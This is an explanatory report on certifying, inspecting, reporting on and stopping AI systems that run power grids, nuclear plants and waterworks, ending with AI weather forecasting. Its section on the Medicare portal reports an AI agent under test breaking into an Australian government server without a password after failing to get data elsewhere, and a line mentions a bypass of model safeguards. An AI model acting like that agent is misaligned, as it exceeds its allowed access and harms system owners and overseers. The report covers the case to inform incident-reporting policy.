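EASA has started to fill these gaps with a draft concept paper, released in June 2026, that adds reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). It invited comments until 12 August. A concept paper is guidance and not law, but it can influence approvals early. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a product when existing rules do not fully cover it.

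The November proposal is also generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026, to write the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list seventeen sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design and pilot training to ground handling. EASA does not appear to have published the second proposal by September 2026, when its list of recent AI work included the first proposal and the June draft but not the second proposal.

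Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped EASA write the first proposal included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA, the American regulator. The FAA's participation makes European and American regulators more likely to accept similar evidence. However, companies with an interest in selling AI also helped decide what they and other sellers will have to prove.

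### An approval, step by step

The example applicant here is the grid controller that, in the imagined blackout, misread a rare pattern of demand and sent too much power towards country C.

The developer and the operator first define the conditions in which the controller may work, which EASA calls its operational domain. For a grid, they would state the range of demand, how many lines can be out of service, how much wind and solar power can be on the grid, and which sensors must be working. EASA also suggests that regulators ask which uses are off limits.

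Such definitions are harder to write than they look. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA's method depends on them but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them, and proposes a framework for doing so. In the blackout, total demand may have been ordinary and only its distribution between cities unusual. In that case, a definition that covered only total demand would have allowed the controller to keep operating.

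The regulator next considers what could go wrong. Following Bye's reasoning, it can start from the AI's worst possible output, and it has to trace the consequences across the border, because it was C's grid that collapsed. The result determines how much evidence the regulator should demand. EASA wants the effort to match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if that output goes unchecked into safety-related work.

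An AI system may also prevent accidents. EASA's June draft would take this into account, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters. If a developer showed that its AI made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable, since rejecting a good controller can also lead to deaths. But a controller might prevent many small faults, which are easy to count, and cause one rare disaster that no trial was long enough to reveal.

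An assessor then examines the training data and the model. With conventional software, an engineer can trace each function back to a written requirement. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so EASA expects evidence of how the developer selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether it represents the conditions of use. Five years of records from B's grid might contain no example of the fatal pattern. The developer could add simulated examples, or narrow the operating conditions so that the controller hands over to conventional equipment when the pattern appears. Bye holds that the requirements for verifying and validating a system should not change with the technology inside it. EASA agrees that AI must not lower the level of safety, but concludes that AI needs additional evidence to reach that level.

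Tests should cover normal operation, faults and extreme cases. Testers can disconnect meters, feed in contradictory readings and replay past storms on a simulated copy of the grid. These tests would catch an update that treats a missing reading as zero, but only if testers disconnected the right meter. The operator can also run the controller in shadow mode, in which it makes decisions without carrying them out, and compare those decisions with what the staff did.

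Even a controller that passes should start with limited authority. The operator could cap how much it may change the flow on any line within a minute, and reserve control of the lines to C for human operators. The operator could raise the caps as evidence accumulates. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs training, useful alerts and a realistic way to take over. A cap is likely to help more than a person when an overload develops in seconds.

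ONR based its report on a project with companies including Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines. The project examined two uses of supervised learning to interpret images and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with Britain's existing rules. ONR does not treat this as a formal regulatory position, and one aim of the project was to speed up the use of AI. Neither case involved AI that controls a reactor, so the finding is of limited help with closed-loop control. An independent team will assess any real application, which is a useful precaution.

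Once the controller is running, its operator has to keep checking that the approval is still valid, because a model can become unreliable without any change to its software. For example, when households install solar panels or a large factory closes, the incoming data can gradually diverge from the model's training data, which engineers call data drift. The operator should compare live data with the approved operating conditions and reduce the controller's authority when they no longer match. EASA would also have regulators ask how operators detect misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour.

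Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model, even if the product keeps its name. Repeating the whole approval each time would overwhelm a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this problem for medical devices. It can approve a plan in advance that describes which changes a developer will make and how the developer will test them, and only changes outside the plan need a new application. Under such a plan, the developer of the grid controller could retrain it on recent demand data, but would need to apply again before adding a new type of sensor or raising a cap.

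### The RegLab exercise

Nuclear regulators have rehearsed parts of this process in RegLab, the joint exercise on AI that spots anomalies in live plant data. RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a case with no licence at stake. The idea came from Britain, where ONR and the Environment Agency ran a sandbox that ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes as the first in nuclear regulation anywhere. An international pilot followed in 2024 (Sefta and Smeatham, *International Regulatory Sandbox*, 2025). It covered AI that plans maintenance by itself and AI that writes safety documents.

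The current project belongs to the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. NEA's *International RegLab Project* sets out four exercises between March 2025 and August 2027, and states that taking part is neither a shortcut to approval nor an endorsement of a product. Nuclear regulators from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States belong to the project, along with a South Korean research institute.

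According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, the hypothetical AI in the first exercise was meant to detect faults early, track how the plant's risk changes, help schedule maintenance, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. About thirty regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists discussed the case in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025.

A fault that the AI misses can be dangerous if the operator has relied on its monitoring to narrow a safety margin and run the plant closer to its limits. If the AI only adds to the warnings that staff already receive, a missed fault leaves the plant about as safe as before.

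The participants also prepared a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures against diverting nuclear material to weapons), and examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers in response to the proposal to run closer to the limits. One option was to have a rule-based program or a physics model confirm the AI's output, and another was to use the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional analysis. They also suggested having someone independent verify the training data and setting tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for.

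Participants expected AI systems to "show their working", as OECD NEA puts it, with justifications that an auditor can check and quantify. They saw advantages in giving regulators live access to plant data, but worried that this could shift legal responsibility. A regulator who received a warning at the same time as the operator and did nothing might well share the blame.

The group saw considerable value in AI monitoring but concluded that it remains hard to justify technically. It recommended working groups on verification standards, the practical limits of AI applications and the remaining risks. The regulators and companies largely agreed on which evidence to ask for, but they did not settle how much would be enough. They could not have settled this from a hypothetical case, because it had no real model whose errors they could count.

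### How much testing is enough

Two papers from 1993 explain why tests alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Both papers are about ordinary software, but their argument applies equally to AI.

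If failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free trial long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing it. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / r, or about 3/r hours.

A common target is one failure in ten million hours, roughly what aviation rules allow for a failure that would seriously endanger a large aircraft without destroying it. A trial to show that a system meets this target would need 30 million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years on one installation or 3.4 years on 1,000 installations. If one failure occurs during the trial, the total rises to about 47 million hours. For catastrophic aircraft failures, the target is a hundred times stricter, so the trial would need to be a hundred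 times longer.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if the only evidence about software is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. Ten years without a failure at a waterworks is therefore rather weak evidence that the software will run for another ten years without one.

This arithmetic is a good reason for countries to pool their data. If K-water's 43 plants all ran the same software, they would accumulate about 377,000 hours a year and need eighty years to reach 30 million. After one year without a failure, K-water could claim with 95% confidence only that the 43 plants would average fewer than three failures a year in total. Few countries have a thousand similar installations of any system that controls infrastructure. An international body could combine the records of many operators, so that a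 small country could rely on experience it would never collect by itself.

Pooling operating hours works only if the installations are alike in the ways that matter. If half of the plants run an older version, their hours count as evidence about the newer one only if someone can justify assuming that the two behave similarly. Operating conditions must also be similar. Millions of hours of successful dosing on clear reservoir water don't establish how a model will perform on a muddy tropical river. Pooling 1,000 installations over 3.4 years still covers only 3.4 years of weather. A controller that can't handle a once-in-thirty-years heatwave may have a perfect record until one occurs, and then fail in hundreds of places at once.

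Retraining is an even greater obstacle because, strictly, each new version starts again at zero hours. If a developer retrains every three months, 1,000 installations collect about 2.2 million hours on each version, which supports a claim of one failure in about 730,000 hours. Reaching the original target in three months would take about 13,700 installations. Evidence from earlier versions still counts if the changes were small, but how much it counts depends on an engineering argument, not on the formula.

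The count of failures also depends on somebody noticing them. A slightly wrong chlorine dose may never be recorded. If a relay blocks a bad command from the AI, the operator might report no failure, even though the command should count as one.

Older equipment around the AI greatly reduces the testing needed. An operator might show that the AI produces a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 hours, and that the separate shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below one in ten million hours. Showing the first takes 30,000 failure-free hours, about 3.4 years on a single installation, and showing the second takes about 3,000 successful shutdown tests. Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat below 95%, because either estimate could be wrong. An operator could still do this testing without waiting for data from a thousand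 others.

Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence too readily, because engineers cannot demonstrate independence at these rates by testing either. A relay that measures current with its own sensor is plausibly independent of the AI, unlike a backup program that reads the same faulty meter. Inspectors would therefore do better to study wiring diagrams than to watch a model give correct answers for another month.

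### Three ways of checking across borders

States already undergo three quite different kinds of international checks. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how its members oversee aviation safety. The IAEA carries out safeguards inspections, and countries review each other's national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

| | ICAO audits | IAEA safeguards | Review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety |
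|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Auditors from ICAO or on loan from member states | IAEA inspectors whom the state has accepted | Nobody; delegates meet in Vienna |
| What they see | The aviation authority's laws, staff, licences and records, with some visits to companies | Nuclear material, accounts, seals and camera recordings at declared sites, and further places in states that accept an additional protocol | A report by the government and its answers to questions |
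| What the public learns | Each state's scores and any unresolved serious safety concerns | General conclusions about states, but few details of any plant | A summary of the meeting, and national reports if governments release them |
| What they cannot compel | The state to correct a fault, or an airline to stop flying | Entry to a site when the government refuses | Any change, or even a full answer |

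An audit on ICAO's model would show whether country B's regulator had the legal powers, money and expertise to carry out an approval. EASA's suggested questions about a regulator's own capability would be a good start. They cover what expertise, documents and test evidence an authority needs and which parts it can review itself. One team could assess a whole country this way, without visiting every grid and waterworks. But the team would check only a sample of the regulator's work, so B's regulator could get a high score and still have approved this particular controller carelessly.

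Safeguards inspectors get much closer to the equipment, but they check whether nuclear material is where the state says it is and do not certify that the reactor is safe. The IAEA sends separate safety missions, which governments have to invite.

Even these inspectors depend on the state's cooperation. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could report the refusal to the UN Security Council but could not force its way in.

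Peer review is the easiest method to start because it requires governments to reveal the least. Engineers from other countries can ask pointed questions, and a government that wants a good reputation has some reason to answer them. The weakness is that the government under review writes the report that reviewers rely on. If B's regulator had failed to notice that the controller's training data lacked unusual demand patterns, its report would have omitted the problem, and only a well-informed reader would have thought to ask about it.

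Auditing national regulators seems the best foundation for checking AI in infrastructure, because those regulators have to do the detailed work anyway. Peer review could come first in sectors such as drinking water that have no international safety auditor. Direct inspection would make sense only for systems that could do serious harm abroad, such as a controller on a large cross-border power line.

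### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Many proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model, so it matters what its inspectors can measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, take samples and compare the total with the state's accounts. Producing more plutonium requires reactors and reprocessing plants, which are large and hard to hide.

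Software has no comparable quantity, because an engineer can copy a model in minutes and store it in another country without changing the original. An inspector who counted every declared copy would still know nothing about undeclared ones. The model can also change after the inspection, unlike the contents of a sealed plutonium container.

Software is easier to check than nuclear material in one respect. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. An inspector can compare the hash of an installed model with that of the approved version. This identifies the model far more precisely than inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The hash does not show whether the model is safe. The inspector also has to confirm which computer is connected to the equipment, because the control room could be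 sending commands from a different one.

Hidden copies, a major concern for a treaty that limits frontier models, matter much less for a waterworks, whose operator has no obvious reason to hide a second dosing model. An operator is more likely to install an update without reporting it, or to raise a cap so that the AI can save more money. The savings from Swissgrid's autopilot show how strong that temptation could be elsewhere, although nothing suggests that Swissgrid has given in to it.

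An inspector can look for this kind of change by testing the equipment around the AI. Engineers routinely feed a test current into a protection relay and measure how quickly it signals the breaker to open. They can also check that a cap is still at its approved value and attach a seal to the cabinet. The IAEA's experience with seals, cameras and unannounced visits would be useful here, but its methods for accounting for nuclear material would not.

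### Inspections without giving away weaknesses

Grid operators have a sound objection to these checks. An inspector who learns which relay guards against the AI's mistakes also learns which relay an attacker should disable. *A Review of Standards for Artificial Intelligence Compliance in Nuclear Instrumentation Control* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes nuclear control systems as possible targets for criminals and hostile states, and counts equipment suppliers among the insider threats. Foreign inspectors would add another group of insiders. A developer would also not want a competitor to obtain its model.

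IAEA safeguards offer some precedents. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on site without taking them away. Under the additional protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force, a state can arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. A grid operator could similarly let inspectors read the safety case in a closed room and take away only their conclusions. The government could object to individual inspectors, as it can with IAEA inspectors.

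An agency can also check a result without seeing the data behind it. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' design. An instrument measured the material, and a barrier let through only a yes-or-no signal showing whether it met the agreed criteria. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

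A similar test for AI could run on an isolated copy of the operator's system. Inspectors would bring scenarios that the developer had not seen, so nobody could train the model to pass them. The test computer would report whether the controller stayed within its approved limits, without revealing the grid's layout. Both sides would have to trust that computer. The operator and its national regulator would still need the full results, because a bare "fail" would not help anyone repair the fault.

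Once a system is in use, its operator could edit embarrassing records before giving them to the agency. The operator can prevent that suspicion by sending the agency a hash of each day's log. The agency cannot reconstruct the log from the hash, but if it later asks for the full log, it can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered the log since. This check would not reveal if the operator falsified the log before calculating the hash.

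Neighbouring countries may not need to see inside the system. C mainly needs to know how much harm B's controller could cause across the border. B could promise that the controller will never change the flow on the shared lines by more than, say, 200 megawatts in ten minutes, and install a separate device that enforces the limit. C's engineers could watch a test of the device and then monitor the flow on their own meters, without learning anything about the rest of B's grid.

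## Reporting incidents, investigating them and stopping a system

If B's controller exceeded its 200-megawatt limit, C's engineers would see the change on their own meters, but they would not know why it had happened or whether it would happen again. They would need a report of the fault and an investigation of its cause, and B's grid company might need an order to take the controller out of service. Proposals for an AI agency often give one body power over all three, although they work quite differently. To receive reports, an agency needs a law that requires others to report and a telephone line staffed at all times. To find causes, it needs records, witnesses and usually several months. It may have to order a system restricted or stopped within minutes, before anybody knows the cause, and that order can do more damage than the fault itself.

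Combining the powers can also discourage reporting, because an engineer has less reason to mention a near miss to an office that could immediately shut down her plant.

### Early warning between states

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant two days later, and Moscow confirmed the accident only that evening. In September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if a radioactive release may affect other countries, the government must immediately tell them what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the weather and the radiation levels. Each party also names a contact point available at all hours.

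The duty applies only if the release could matter for radiological safety in another country, and the government that had the accident decides whether it could. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report. It still works reasonably well, partly because a neighbour's instruments would soon detect a large release. With a faulty grid controller, neighbours have nothing to measure until the power flow changes, so they would depend much more on B's honesty.

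The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. For power grids and waterworks, this will matter mainly from December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules start. The developer reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened, so a neighbouring country outside the EU would hear about it only if those authorities passed the report on.

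Some leaders want a wider system. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September 2026 and named cross-border incident reporting as one of the first areas to work on, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

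Until such duties exist, the public record depends largely on journalists. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects cases from the news, so part of the increase may be due to more coverage of AI. They also leave out incidents that never reach the news, such as a grid operator quietly replacing a faulty meter.

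### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a web portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The case shows how long a report can take to get from a developer in one country to a government in another. It is not evidence of how AI behaves in a power plant, because the agent did not control any physical infrastructure.

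The agent used a non-public model and was tasked with researching spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. The agent had first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file.

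OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old test and training runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

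OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, Services Australia would have had the email by 15 August, 26 days sooner. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make companies discover break-ins sooner, and it slightly rewards them for not looking. It also doesn't help if the report goes to a mailbox that nobody checks at night, and the contact points in the 1986 convention would have been a better model than that.

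The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the incident. The *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released on 24 September, covered reporting duties, how agencies share information, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Biometric Update reports that the review found the agent accessed no sensitive personal data. Ministers and OpenAI have made similar statements, and OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but nobody outside government can check the review's evidence.

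The recommendations are also weaker than some news coverage suggests. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

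Two other recommendations are hard to reconcile. The fourth would have officials explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The eighth would have them consider a new criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that fines hardly hurt them. He has a point about fines, but a developer that fears prosecution will probably consult its lawyers before it writes to a government, and that could take longer than 29 days.

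### Investigating causes without assigning blame

Aviation has faced this conflict for decades. Under ICAO's standards on accident investigation (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention), the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The state where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. It notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based. Each may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer.

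The lead state should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and finish the final report within 12 months if possible. Investigators can recommend changes before the investigation ends. A state that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what action it will take or explain why it will take none.

Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than investigating accidents. A national authority can release them if it decides that releasing them matters more than the likely damage to future investigations. These restrictions don't prevent a trial. After Überlingen, BFU investigated the causes, and a Swiss court separately convicted Skyguide managers. Australia could similarly protect what a company reports while leaving the police free to gather their own evidence.

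The rule on who leads an investigation would be hard to apply to the imagined blackout. The wreckage and most of the harm from a plane crash are usually in the same country, but here the harm would be in C and the records in A and B. C would have to ask A and B for nearly all the evidence if it led the investigation, and if B led, it would be investigating its own grid company and regulator. A joint team with a leader from a fourth country would be fairer, and the European grid operators set up something close to that in 2025.

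### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years. Investigators did not trace it to AI, but it tested how countries investigate a grid failure together.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened an expert panel, as EU rules require after an incident of this size. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel, so neither leader came from a country that had lost power. It also included staff from other transmission operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

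The transmission operators, Red Eléctrica in Spain and REN in Portugal, had measurements from the high-voltage network. But the owners of power plants and local distribution networks held much of the evidence about why particular generators had switched off, and the panel could not force them to hand it over. Confidentiality rules slowed the work, and some data was late or incomplete.

The panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025, a little over five months after the blackout, and its final report in March 2026. It found that several problems had combined. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated. The operators calmed the oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants did less to lower it than the operator expected. Then generators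 began to disconnect. Some had been holding the voltage down, so losing them raised it further and caused more to disconnect. The whole process took about a minute and a half. Protection equipment cut the lines to France, which largely confined the collapse to the peninsula.

The panel's recommendations included stronger voltage control, better monitoring of oscillations, and more data sharing between plant owners and network operators. It did not decide who was liable, which was probably wise because Spain was already arguing about blame. The Spanish government's report, published in June 2025, criticised both Red Eléctrica's planning and the power plants that had failed to control voltage. Red Eléctrica and the power companies each held the other mainly responsible.

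Encouragingly, the investigation's experts, who came from many countries, agreed on a technical explanation within eleven months. An AI controller would have made their job harder. They could reconstruct the blackout from measurements and well-understood physics, but to explain a neural network's command they would also have needed the exact model and the data it received. The developer might be outside Europe and have no obligation to give the panel either.

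The panel was also not fully independent, because many of its members came from transmission operators, the kind of company it was investigating. This is hard to avoid, since few other people understand such a grid. Having regulators on the panel helps, and adding an outside specialist in machine learning would too.

### What to put in a report

An investigator is much more likely to succeed if the operator recorded the right things before the failure. For an AI-run system, a useful report needs at least the following, illustrated with the imagined blackout.

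| Item | Example from the blackout | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The installed model's hash and the date of its last update | Other operators can check whether they run the same one |
| Inputs | Demand and line readings for the previous hour, including missing values | Separates a bad sensor from a bad decision |
| Commands issued | "Increase flow towards C by 300 megawatts", with the time | Shows what the AI ordered, and whether the equipment obeyed |
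| Overrides | No human action, and a relay trip eleven seconds later | Shows which barrier worked, and how much time people had |
| Operating state | Closed-loop control, with two lines out for maintenance | Shows whether the AI was inside its approved conditions |

The recorded times have to come from synchronised clocks. In Iberia, investigators needed to know the order in which generators disconnected to explain what happened, and many disconnected within seconds of each other. The operator should also preserve a copy of the model itself, because the next retraining may overwrite it. An investigator could feed the recorded inputs into that copy and see whether it repeats the mistake.

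Operators should report near misses in the same format. If the port, the grid and the airport with the same faulty update had each reported the software version and the missing input, the connection would have been fairly obvious. An operator could send the version, the time and a two-line description within an hour, and keep the detailed inputs, which might help an attacker, on its premises until an investigator needs them.

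### A stop order for a grid controller

Aviation regulators can stop a type of aircraft before investigators know why it crashed. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the type on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Each authority used its power over its own airlines or airspace, and ICAO issued no order. Grounding the aircraft early was sensible because an aircraft on the ground is safe, but a power grid has no comparable safe state, since people need electricity while engineers look for the fault.

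Suppose that B's controller manages three lines into a city and that each can carry 1,000 megawatts (these numbers are invented). The controller corrects the flows every few seconds, so the grid company lets it load each line to 950 megawatts. Human operators need several minutes to respond to a change, so without the AI they would keep each line to 800 megawatts. At six on a winter evening the city draws 2,850 megawatts through the lines, which could safely carry only 2,400 under manual control.

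At that moment a warning arrives that the controller's software version has a dangerous fault. If the regulator orders an immediate disconnection to prevent a blackout, the staff have to find 450 megawatts. Gas plants in the city could supply it, but they take two hours to start. Until then the grid company must either cut off customers or risk a blackout by running the lines closer to their limits than people can manage.

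A staged order would be safer. At six, the operator blocks all commands that affect the lines to C, limits how far the AI may change the flow on the other lines, and starts the gas plants. At eight, when the plants are running, staff reduce the flow on each line to 800 megawatts and take over from the AI. If the AI does something dangerous before then, staff cut off selected customers in a planned sequence, which does harm, but far less than an uncontrolled collapse.

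This plan works only if gas plants have fuel and crews, staff have recently run the grid by hand, and engineers have tested a conventional control program with the AI switched off. A regulator that wants the power to stop a controller must therefore require these preparations when it approves the controller. It could require the operator to run a full shift without the AI twice a year, including once in winter, and to report the results. The licence should also specify who can give a stop order, what happens at each stage, and what evidence the operator needs before it can restart the controller.

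These duties cost money, which reduces the savings that made the AI attractive. They also become more important with time. Swissgrid's staff bought balancing energy themselves until 2025, so in 2026 they could probably do it again at short notice. Ten years later, few people in the control room may have done it. Waterworks have an easier task because many store several hours' supply of treated water, so staff have time to go back to laboratory tests. At the other extreme, abruptly ending solar geoengineering could itself be dangerous.

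The power to order a system stopped should stay with the operator and the national regulator, because they know how much manual control the grid can tolerate. An international body could do what the World Health Organization (WHO) does in epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. An expert committee then advises the WHO's director-general, who decides whether to declare an emergency and issues temporary recommendations. Governments do not have to follow them. In early 2020, many countries imposed travel restrictions over the new coronavirus even though the WHO had advised against them.

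This weakness is partly an advantage for AI in infrastructure. A body that could contact every operator of a faulty model within an hour and recommend limiting the model's authority would achieve most of the benefit of a stop order, without the risk of forcing a hundred grids into manual control at once. However, a careless regulator could ignore the warning, leaving C with only its own relays to protect it.

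### Who holds the switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026 that a government must be able to switch off any AI system it buys, and that this should be a condition of the purchase, Berliner Zeitung reported. She was speaking about AI in general, but the demand suits infrastructure well, particularly in small countries that buy control software from abroad and have little influence over how developers build it.

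An episode in June 2026 shows the risk of relying on an AI system that can be switched off from another country. The US government directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Nothing suggests that any grid depended on them. If a grid outside the US had, its operator would have lost the system controlling it because of a foreign government's order, with no guarantee that anyone had considered the effect on the grid.

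The main objection to an off switch is that an attacker can use it too. In December 2015 hackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, which cut off about 225,000 customers. A function that let a developer or an agency stop one model everywhere would be an even better target, because an attacker could trigger it on the coldest evening of the year without understanding any of the grids it affected. The Ukrainian crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand, which is also a good reason to keep trained staff.

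A switch in the operator's own control room, with no connection to the internet, would give Mottley most of what she wants with much less of this danger. It should hand control to the tested fallback instead of just cutting the AI's power, and leave the alarms and displays working. The developer or an international body could still send a warning, digitally signed to prove where it came from, but a person in the control room would decide whether to turn the switch. That decision takes some minutes, so the relays and caps around the controller must be able to contain a fault for at least that long.

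## AI in weather forecasting and climate intervention

An AI weather model produces a forecast, and people decide what to do about it. The model controls no equipment, so it needs no switch of this kind. That is partly why meteorologists already use AI every day, while nuclear regulators are still working through hypothetical cases. By contrast, software that steered solar geoengineering would act on the atmosphere itself, but so far it has run only in computer simulations.

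### How AI forecasts the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since 25 February 2025. On 1 July that year it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). The second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It also predicts ocean waves and more conditions on land and in the stratosphere, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues.

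ECMWF's older system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from the physics of moving air, heat and moisture. AIFS instead learned from past weather, by predicting each "analysis" (a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment) from the previous one. To make a forecast, it starts from the latest analysis, predicts the atmosphere six hours later, and repeats the step from that prediction. Lang and Magnusson describe this method in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, so an early error affects every later step.

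Lang and Magnusson also note that the first AI models tended to produce maps that were too smooth, which is a serious fault in a tool for warnings. Developers had usually trained them to minimize squared error. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, with winds of 120 km/h in that town and 40 km/h in the other. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 80 km/h in both. A weather service that issues warnings at 100 km/h would warn neither town, although one is certain to be hit.

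ECMWF trained its AI ensemble on a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, y is what happened, and E means the average. The formula penalises distance from the outcome but gives credit for spread among the forecasts. An ensemble that always predicts 80 km/h scores 40, whichever town the storm hits. One split evenly between 40 and 120 km/h scores 40 − 20 = 20. Training therefore rewards the model for including both possibilities in the ensemble, and the forecaster sees a 50% chance of dangerous wind in each town.

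The AI ensemble outperforms physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, according to ECMWF (2025). But its grid is coarser than that of the physics-based IFS, with points about 31 kilometres apart instead of 9, so it can miss a downpour that floods a single valley. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model was still better than several leading AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They tested models older than the current AIFS, so the gap may have narrowed, but the finding is still a reason to keep both kinds of model.

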